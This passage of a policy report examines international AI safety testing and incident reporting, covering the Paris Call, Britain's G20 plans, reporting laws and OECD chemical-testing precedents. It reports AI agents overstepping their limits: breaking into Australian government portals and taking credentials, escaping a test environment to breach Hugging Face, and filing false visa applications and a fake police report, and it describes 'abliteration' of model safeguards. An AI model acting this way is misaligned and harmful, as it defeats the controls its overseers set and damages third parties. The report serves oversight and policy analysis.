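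Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access. It could help British testing companies grow, for example by setting requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. It could also study ways to verify claims about AI systems and trace what AI agents have done. AISI could do much of this work without access to unreleased American models.

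## What can a coalition do without the United States as a signatory?

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 government leaders, company executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration on the most advanced AI models. Its signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic, which own leading models, but not the US government, which had put AISI's access to those models in doubt in September.

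There is no evidence that the September dispute led to the Call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on a French government communiqué, describes the meeting as continuing talks held at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. The signatories also cite a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". This seems to be the appeal for stronger human oversight that leaders from more than 20 countries made on 21 September, three days before Politico reported the White House's request. France didn't sign that appeal, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

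### Who attended and who signed

Governments have published different lists of the states that signed. The table compares the lists in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch foreign ministry's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026).

| States | Took part | On the Canadian list | On the Dutch list |
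|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes |
| United States | Yes, through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | No | No |

Six states certainly signed, but Britain's signature is unconfirmed. The Dutch list came out the morning after the Canadian one and adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, which could have signed overnight. But it also has one company fewer, which is odd for an update, and its nine states are exactly those whose leaders took part, so the ministry may have used the list of participants by mistake. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still counted six states that evening, though Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan among the first supporters. The British government's account, *PM call with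 President Macron of France* (2026), says that Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the discussion but not that he signed anything.

The number of companies also varies by source. The French communiqué refers to seven whose executives took part, while the Canadian list has ten that signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list leaves out Sakana AI. Four civil-society groups also signed, including LawZero, which the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio leads. Google, Meta and the Chinese government did not sign. The declaration remains open to other signatories.

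### What the signatories promised

| Subject | All signatories | States | Developers | Deadline, named body or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Set up a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | No separate promise | Support tests by qualified independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | Names the Network as a possible help |
| Publication | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | No separate promise | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | None |
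| Warnings | Share information about serious incidents and explore whether a new mechanism would help | Give whistleblowers confidential channels | No separate promise | None |
| Accountability | Ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage | Install ways to shut down their models and work on clearer internal governance | Refers to national authorities without naming any |

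Researchers share the joint commitments on evaluation and warnings but make no separate promises. The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties. The Network is the only testing body it names, and the signatories "recognize the role" that such networks can play. They don't give it money, staff or a task, and they don't say who will run the repository.

The promise on independent evaluation is particularly loose. Developers will support such evaluation where it is "proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so they could keep deciding which evaluators see a model, and when. Anthropic could have signed this in August and still launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. A developer that held back a model because the White House asked could also argue that it was following an existing arrangement.

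Developers made a firmer commitment to shutdown mechanisms, which must also work during training and internal use. But the commitment covers only operations within the developer's control, so it doesn't apply to copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. The signatories also didn't agree on what should trigger a shutdown, so a developer could install a working mechanism and never use it.

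"Strict compliance" with national safety standards is a demanding promise only in countries with demanding standards. On liability, governments only recognise in the declaration that laws are needed to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. ABC Color overstates this by reporting that they committed themselves to clarifying it.

Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version call for urgent results in "verification", transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the Canadian version omits "verification". This makes little practical difference, because none of the versions explains how to verify that a developer has kept its promises.

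### Is a voluntary declaration worth having?

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the Call for lacking enforcement power. Stanciuc also notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, so they could run the same test, get the same result and disagree about whether it was acceptable. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué has no timetable or sanctions.

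Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the declaration's content, but that it would never work unless regulators followed it up, because voluntary standards hadn't worked before. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that the commitments might achieve little without the United States and China.

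Companies had already made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, which the signatories cite, so the French presidency is being generous when it defends the Call as the first declaration to bring together commitments from AI companies for a coordinated international response. A better argument for the Call is that a voluntary text can include parties that would never have accepted a binding one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could sign without waiting for Washington. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could supervise models differently while sharing more information about risks. An open text suits that approach because countries can join whether they have strict laws or none.

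This openness will make the Call hard to tighten later. A small group can agree on demanding terms and then admit others who accept them, but the Paris signatories began with loose terms and invited everyone. New members may resist anything stricter than what they signed.

The critics are right about independent testing and liability, where a signatory could do almost nothing and still claim to have complied. The repository is more promising because the signatories could build it without a new law or a regulator, and anyone could see whether it existed. Its usefulness would depend on how they interpreted "non-sensitive", which they left undefined. If each developer decides for itself, developers could share reassuring results and keep alarming ones private.

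### Why the United States led a different coalition

The US government does not object to coalitions in general. In mid-November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains that AI depends on.

According to Anews, the signatories want to protect sensitive technologies, energy infrastructure, digital platforms and transport networks, and to avoid relying too heavily on any one supplier. They also agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. The State Department argued that no country could do all this alone, and the Paris signatories had made a similar argument about the risks of advanced models.

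Six of the Network's ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration. Only two, Canada and France, certainly signed the Paris Call, though the total is four if the Dutch list is correct. The two groups of signatories may come to overlap more, since the Financial Times reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration the following week.

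The difference between the two tasks may explain why the United States leads a coalition on supply chains but tests models through agreements with individual developers. It can't secure its chip supply alone, because many of the factories, machines and minerals are in other countries. The Netherlands, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government can arrange tests with them directly. In a testing coalition, it would have to share information it can now keep to itself, and it would get less in return.

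This explanation is an inference from what each side needs, and the two declarations don't prove it. Signing one declaration doesn't mean rejecting the other, and Bessent's presence in Paris suggests Washington at least wanted to follow the discussion. Britain also divides its work by task. It joined the American coalition on supply chains, gets unreleased models through arrangements with developers, and coordinates the Network's work on methods.

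### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026. Burnham had already promised to use it to pursue a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). That article appeared two days before the White House's request became public, so the plan doesn't seem to have been a response to it either.

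Burnham gave more details to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants the G20's leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027, a date that IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four "guardrails" for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
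- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first three closely resemble promises in the Paris Call. Britain's main additions are practical. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham said he was opening up the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. He did not promise them access to models, which AISI couldn't provide without the developers' consent.

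The compact is also a year away. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world couldn't wait for the Manchester summit. He was responding to a letter from AISI, which believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He told the committee that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

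A G20 agreement would need the support of the United States and China, which both stayed out of the Paris Call. Politico reported in December that a senior figure familiar with the British government's discussions favoured something like a "coalition of the willing". Another called the plan a potential victory for middle powers. Burnham would probably start with private talks and avoid a big push in Miami, where he takes over the G20 presidency from President Trump. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of the Politico report, notes that the coalition of the willing on Ukraine has worked on a security plan for nearly two years without producing one.

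Britain can therefore seek either a compact that every G20 member accepts, which may be about as loose as the Paris Call, or a stricter one among fewer states. The stricter compact is awkward for Britain because it acts as a broker, and a broker is supposed to bring the reluctant parties in. Britain also depends on American models, so it would have to press Washington on common rules while relying on it not to interfere with AISI's tests.

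### What states can do without guaranteed access

Countries can test a model once it is on sale, for instance to see whether its safeguards work in their own languages. But by the time they test it, criminals may have had access for weeks, and the testers usually can't switch its safeguards off. They also can't test a model such as Mythos 5.1 while its developer restricts it to American organisations.

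Open-weight models allow much deeper testing, because testers can remove the safeguards and train the model further without the developer's help. The Paris Call's signatories acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a way of altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. A group of states could therefore measure how much time and money it takes to abliterate each major open-weight model soon after its release, and test what the altered model can do. The results would help governments prepare, although nobody could recall the copies already in circulation.

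Open-weight models can't substitute for the best closed ones, however. If an open-weight model fails a test, a government can't predict from that result when a more capable closed model will pass. But the government will have a tested method to use when the closed model becomes available.

Common methods are the easiest thing for the signatories to agree on, and the Network has already written some. The signatories could use its guidance as the standard format for the repository. States without access to unreleased models could also influence how those models are tested, if they develop a method good enough for AISI or the American testing centre to use. But they would have to develop it on older models, so it might miss problems that appear only in newer ones.

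States could also pool their staff. If each of the six certain signatories lent five testers, the team would have 30 people, well below AISI's technical staff of more than 100. But one team of 30 could probably design better tests than six teams of five, because the best design matters more than the number of designs. The signatories promised to strengthen technical cooperation but committed no people or money to it. Burnham's offer could give visiting testers somewhere to work, though AISI's arrangements with developers might prevent them from accessing unreleased models.

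None of these options makes a developer hand over a model before release, but states could try to do so by making a test a condition of selling the model in their markets. Suppose a developer would earn 5 from a model in each of three countries, and preparing the model for an outside test costs 8. If each country insists on a separate test, the developer would lose 3 in each and would do better not to sell there. If all three accept the result of a single test, it earns 15, pays 8 and has a good reason to cooperate. Such conditions therefore work best with mutual recognition. Unfortunately, the Paris signatories promised only to make their results comparable.

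If pressure from Washington meant that defying the White House cost the developer another 20, the total cost would be 28, and it would take at least six such countries to outweigh it. These countries would also suffer if the developer refused, because their hospitals and businesses would lose access to the model. Their threat is more credible when a rival developer sells a similar model and accepts the test.

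The European Union is the obvious place to make testing a condition of market access. Half of the certain signatories (Finland, France and the Netherlands) belong to its large market, where the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to models. That is a stronger power than anything in the Paris Call. Macron is also willing to talk about keeping products out. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reports that he called for a ban on AI that poses a risk to children. Some developers might welcome a legal duty to allow testing. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws in November that would include audits and independent evaluators. But neither a market condition nor a British testing law would help against American export controls.

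## Who must be told when an AI system causes an incident abroad?

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training and testing opened non-public files on an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The website belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and publishes statistics about it. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was experimental, meant only for internal use, and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

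OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI took "way too long" and that writing to a public mailbox was "unacceptable", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

### Where 92 days went

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The times are Australian. When the breach happened, it was still 18 June in the United States, the date most reports give.

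| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia finds the email in its daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
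| 16 September | The Directorate contacts OpenAI |
| 17 September | Services Australia briefs its minister's advisers |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

For the first 54 days, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. It found out by reviewing billions of earlier training and test runs, which it did because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July. Better monitoring might have made a difference during those 54 days, but a faster way to send warnings would not have, because nobody had a warning to send.

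Australia learned of the breach 29 days after OpenAI did. The company told the press that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based largely on the Guardian's reporting, adds that OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before sending a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, in September, before the breach became public. Marles says Altman didn't mention it.

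For the last nine days, the matter was with the Australian government. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to find the email, and then a weekend added to the delay. The agency rated the incident's impact "low". It hadn't contacted the AI Safety Institute by 19 September, when someone in the minister's office asked whether it had.

A shared channel could therefore have saved at most 38 of the 92 days, and only if OpenAI had been willing to use it before finishing its investigation. On the Australian side, the simplest improvement would have been to write to the Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for cyber defence. It contacted OpenAI the day after it heard about the case.

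The email also said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, and a briefing for the minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI corrected the claim in an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which IT-Online quotes as saying that the agent had retrieved credentials. Early warnings will often contain mistakes like this, so the sender has to keep updating them.

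OpenAI had more than one Australian government to tell. Its agents had also retrieved non-public material from a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and used an exposed access key to query a reporting system at Victoria's health department. Both agencies belong to state governments. The agents also tried to bypass access controls at a fourth body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but failed.

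### Which reporting laws applied

Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, and a task force is examining whether OpenAI broke it. But that prohibition does not itself require anyone to notify the victim. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law at the time, and the government hopes to introduce one in 2027.

In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether these laws covered the attack on Hugging Face. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own.

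Arnold and Llerena thought the laws arguably didn't apply. The three states define a critical safety incident identically, using four categories. Three categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Hugging Face attack might meet some of these conditions, but probably not all of them. The Medicare case seems even less likely to qualify, because an agent copying files and statistics from one website is far from catastrophic.

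Arnold and Llerena object that under these laws a developer needs to know whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, before it has to report. Developers often can't tell until somebody has investigated, and a report is supposed to start that investigation.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Under its code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, the first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These rules probably did not cover an internal model that took statistics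 from an Australian website.

The next table is a thought experiment. It includes existing rules, some later rules and proposals, and assumes that each was in force, covered the Medicare case and set a deadline that ran from 12 August.

| Rule or proposal | Deadline | Who receives the report | Latest date for a first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal for a national security incident regime | 24 hours | A government agency | 13 August |
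| New York's law | 72 hours | A state office | 15 August |
| EU code of practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The EU's AI Office | 17 August |
| Moran's bill in the US Congress | 7 days | The US Commerce Department | 19 August |
| California's law | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The state's emergency office | 27 August |

Even the slowest of these would have produced a report two weeks before OpenAI's email. But none of the reports would have gone to Australia, which would have had to wait for an American or European office to pass the news on.

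### From a developer to its home government

On 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Congress had still passed no law on what counts as an AI incident, how to report one or who should investigate. The White House had prepared a framework for overseeing advanced models, but it didn't include a process for companies to report incidents publicly. The framework's text wasn't public. Officials showed it to companies at a meeting in August but didn't let them photograph it.

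A month later, the administration took a harder line. In late September, Anthropic had discovered that its Claude model had submitted fictitious visa applications on the State Department's website and sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a killing. On 9 October, the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, responded that AI companies must report every security breach immediately and repair the harm. President Trump had created the task force days before, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes.

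The Force called notification a critical national security duty and said it would not tolerate late reports. But according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the Force didn't specify the penalty for a late report. Because the requirement came in a statement rather than a statute, a company that ignored it would more clearly risk angering the administration than being fined.

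On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency, CISA, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and so breaks the limits or security measures its operator set. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Under the practices, developers should first meet any legal reporting duties, then voluntarily send information about both kinds of event to the American testing centre and the National Security Agency.

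This definition fits the Medicare and Hugging Face cases much better than the state laws do, because it doesn't depend on how much harm the agent caused. But it has a gap, because the practices treat an action as instructed even if the agent was obeying an instruction that an outsider hid in a web page. A foreign ministry whose files the agent opened that way would want to know just as urgently.

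Two proposals would make reporting compulsory. One, a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity, such as a model that resists shutdown or the theft of a model's weights. Commerce would then have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders of the most serious incidents, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

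The other proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), would have the developer write a "national security case" before releasing a model, setting out its claims about why the release is safe. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. If a developer had claimed that its agents couldn't leave their test environment, a single escape would have to be reported even if it did no damage. But because the case is written before a public release, internal models like those in the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents might not have one yet. The rule would have to start earlier to cover them.

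Agreeing on the wording of any reporting trigger may take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, but four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

A home government that receives a report may also not pass it on to other countries. California's emergency office can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't list foreign governments. Arnold and Llerena criticise US states that restrict sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. They argue that this information is most useful to federal national security officials, and much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

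### From a developer to the country affected

The October practices come closest to dealing with what went wrong in Australia. They ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including systems it only passed through on the way to its target, and to give the security teams of those affected timelines and transcripts.

OpenAI has made a similar promise. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company would now notify those affected immediately and send regular updates. It is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon said OpenAI had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information" and would support mandatory reporting. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry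 that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any within days.

These promises don't settle where a developer should send a warning. If every developer arranged a contact with every government, the arrangements would multiply as bilateral deals do. Ten governments could instead keep a shared list of ten offices, one per country, that answer at night and at weekends. The list would contain almost nothing secret, so a coalition is well suited to keeping it. The Network could start one with its existing members, but most would have to list a cyber defence agency, since few testing institutes can take a government portal offline. Each country would still have to monitor its own inbox, and the coalition could check this by sending test messages and timing the replies.

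The developer and the affected government also have to agree on who else may know. Services Australia's head of information security wanted OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. Ministerial staff had read that OpenAI would disclose some incidents within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but they didn't know whether the Medicare breach was one of these incidents.

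Secrecy made sense while the portal was still open to attack. Once the portal was offline, on 15 September, there was less technical reason for secrecy, although staff still had to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. A standard rule could require both sides to keep the details private until the weakness is closed, up to a fixed time limit. With such a rule, the two sides would not have had to negotiate during the incident.

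### From one government to another

Australia could have used its own case to warn others. Its agreement with Britain covers information about AI risks, but the published overview gives no deadline for sharing that information. The Paris Call's signatories later promised to share information about serious incidents, also without a deadline.

Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement with them. They expect the EU's AI Office to receive incident reports that would help protect the United States, and think the US and its close allies should build a system for sharing them. Without a confidentiality agreement, the AI Office could know about a danger to another country and be unable to send it the report.

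A common format would make reports easier to pass on. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, published a reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 items, seven of them mandatory, include what happened, how severe the harm was and what kind of system was involved. The framework is voluntary and specifies no deadline or recipient, so it would not have made OpenAI write to Australia any sooner. It could, however, help a Japanese official compare an Australian report with a Canadian one.

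Many countries have few arrangements of their own to connect to an international reporting system. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose writing group includes researchers from Beijing's AI safety institute, assessed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

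Governments that don't trust each other have a further reason to talk, because a country whose ministry is broken into by an AI agent may at first take it for a foreign intelligence operation. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a dialogue whose next exchange was due by November. One government could use such a channel to tell the other that an agent from a company in its country had entered the other's systems, that the government hadn't ordered it, and that the company had stopped the agent.

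A government can't send that message until it knows about the incident, so it depends on the developer to report quickly. In the Medicare case, the developer itself took 54 days to find out. The receiving government would also have to believe the message, even though a spy agency could use the same excuse. Logs from the agent's run would make the explanation more convincing, but they might also reveal how the agent got in.

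The channel also covers only two countries. If a Chinese AI agent damaged systems in Kenya, Kenya would have to learn about it from the company, the Chinese government or another country that had been told.

### From one developer to another

The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides on the Forum's work for a May 2026 workshop, divides the subject matter into weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

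The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. In the slides, information sharing is a continuous exchange in several directions, whereas incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority within a set time. So the Forum's arrangement has no legal deadline, and its stated purpose doesn't guarantee that a foreign victim will be told.

Telling other developers about an incident can prevent a second one. If one developer learns that its agents found a way out of a common type of test environment, competitors who use the same software need to know about it before their next test, but they don't need to know which website the agents visited afterwards. Information about such weaknesses suits a closed group of developers because they can act on it at once, while most governments could only keep it on record.

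According to the slides, information exchanges among developers should be designed so that they don't accidentally trigger a duty to report. An engineer who describes a new jailbreak to a competitor may help both companies. If the law treated that conversation as the discovery of a reportable incident, company lawyers might tell engineers to stop having it. But too broad an exemption would let developers consider an incident "shared" without telling the victim. It would be better to protect exchanges among developers and keep a separate duty to warn anyone whose systems an agent has entered.

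A coalition of more than 120 organisations has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to a short summary on Note. Developers, cloud companies and operators of critical infrastructure would report unauthorised access, data breaches and near misses involving AI agents. They would also notify affected parties promptly and keep the prompts and records of what the agents did. The exchange would include some of the likely victims, who are missing from a forum of developers.

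### Why a developer might keep quiet

A developer that reports an incident may face lawsuits and bad publicity, and may show attackers or competitors where its safeguards failed. These fears are reasonable, since OpenAI's apology to Australia didn't prevent a criminal law review, and California later sued the company over dozens of incidents. Arnold and Llerena add that when reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose more attract more scrutiny.

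Suppose a developer loses 10 units by reporting an incident, and 40 if it hides the incident and somebody finds out. A developer that cares only about these losses will report when the chance of discovery is above 25% (10 ÷ 40). If legal protection lowers the loss from reporting to 4, it will report when the chance is above 10%. If instead a fine raises the loss from getting caught to 80, the threshold falls to 12.5%. With both, the threshold is 5%.

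The chance of discovery varies widely between cases. Hugging Face detected its own breach. Services Australia seems to have learned of the breach in its portal only from OpenAI's email, almost 12 weeks later, so the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had said nothing. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting it. The delay looks more like the result of wanting to confirm every fact first than an attempt to hide the breach, and fines for concealment wouldn't necessarily prevent that kind of delay.

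A short first notice would help more. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law could require a simple notice at once and the details later when a full report would interfere with stopping an incident. Moran's bill and the EU code also let developers report in stages. The Forum warns in its slides that deadlines can be too short for thorough analysis, but that is a reason not to demand a complete report in a day. OpenAI could have told Services Australia on 12 August that an agent had entered its portal and that the company was still investigating.

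Several protections would make reporting easier. Moran's bill would protect sensitive and classified information. Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. They also warn against basing the duty to report on a company's own risk assessments without specifying how thorough these must be, because a company could then avoid reporting by not looking for risks.

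Protection from lawsuits is more controversial. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit, argues that a well-designed reporting system reduces the legal risk, because a company that has taken part, learned from others' incidents and made improvements can show a court that it acted reasonably. This is plausible for a company that made the improvements, but if it repeatedly reported the same fault without fixing it, the reports would be evidence against it.

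The National Law Review's summary of the October practices predicts that the new definitions will appear in lawsuits, and advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that some documents stay privileged. This may be sound advice for the company, but following it could keep the most useful details from other developers and the victim.

A reasonable compromise would bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. Reporting early would then not hurt a developer's case in court, though it also wouldn't shield the developer from liability for harm it should have prevented. Complete immunity would go too far, because it would leave a foreign agency to pay for rebuilding its own systems.

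### When to warn everyone

A broad alert is useful when many recipients can do something about the danger, and harmful when it tells attackers about a weakness that nobody has fixed. Like a test result, a warning can often be split:

| What happened | Whom to warn privately, at once | What to tell a wider group |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gets into one agency's website | The agency and its national cyber defence body | The type of weakness, once the agency has closed it |
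| An agent uses an unknown flaw in common software | Whoever maintains the software | The flaw and the repair together, or the flaw alone if attackers are already using it |
| Agents escape from a test environment | Anyone whose systems they entered, and developers with the same set-up | What the agents did, without the method, within days |
| An agent files false applications or police reports | The office that received them | A description, so that similar offices can check their records |
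| An agent enters a rival state's systems | That state's government, with evidence that it was an accident | A joint account, if the two governments can agree on one |
| A near miss that affected no outsider | The home country's testing institute | Regular summaries without company names |

The Medicare case called for both kinds of warning. Services Australia and the Signals Directorate needed to know about the weakness in the portal. But OpenAI had also learned that agents looking for public statistics would sometimes break into government websites to get them, and every country that publishes statistics had reason to want to know that. OpenAI could have told all the Network's members this in August without naming Australia or explaining how the agent got in. Other governments could then have searched their own records for signs of similar visits.

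The flaws that AI models found in PHP in October clearly warranted a broad alert, because website owners worldwide had to act. A private warning to a few governments would have left most of those owners exposed.

Near misses are probably the most instructive events, since they show what might go wrong before anyone is hurt, but there could be a great many. An office that receives hundreds of trivial notices a week may treat the serious one the way Services Australia treated OpenAI's email. Monthly or quarterly summaries would preserve most of the lessons, provided that any event that reached an outside system was still reported immediately.

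Neither the developer nor the affected government should decide alone to keep a warning private, because it may embarrass both of them. A testing institute in a third country could receive a copy of the first notice and publish a general description after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless the affected government showed that the weakness could still be exploited. AISI could do this for Australia under their existing partnership, but another institute would have to do it if the agent came from one of AISI's own tests.

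## What do older shared-testing arrangements show?

Governments have long relied on one another's tests of pesticides, firewalls and airliners, and a few share intelligence in a similar way. The people who set up these arrangements had to decide when a government should accept a result it didn't produce, and what it could do if the result turned out to be wrong.

### Chemicals: shared data, separate decisions

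A company that wants to sell a new pesticide has to show regulators how it affects health and the environment. The company runs the tests itself or hires a laboratory, and pays about €21.5 million for them on average, according to the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*. If every country required its own tests, the company would pay for much of the work several times.

Under a 1981 agreement described in *Mutual Acceptance of Data*, OECD governments must accept safety data from another member country if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines, which prescribe how to carry out each test, and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The rule doesn't cover data from clinical trials. All 38 OECD members and seven other countries now take part, according to the OECD.

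Good Laboratory Practice covers how a laboratory plans, performs, reports and archives a study, so that somebody else can later reconstruct what happened (European Commission, *Good Laboratory Practice*, 2014). Each country inspects its own laboratories, and a 1989 decision sets out how governments recognise each other's inspections. A Japanese regulator therefore doesn't need to visit a laboratory in Brazil. If it has good reason to doubt a study done there, it can ask the Brazilian authorities about the laboratory.

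These rules followed a scandal in the 1970s, when American inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large private testing company, had fabricated results that regulators had relied on. The United States then wrote rules for laboratories, and the OECD adopted its principles soon afterwards.

The OECD sums up its Mutual Acceptance of Data system for chemicals as "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere". Governments promise to accept the data, but each still makes its own assessment, so the same studies can lead one country to ban a pesticide and another to allow it. AI institutes could similarly promise to accept each other's test results without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

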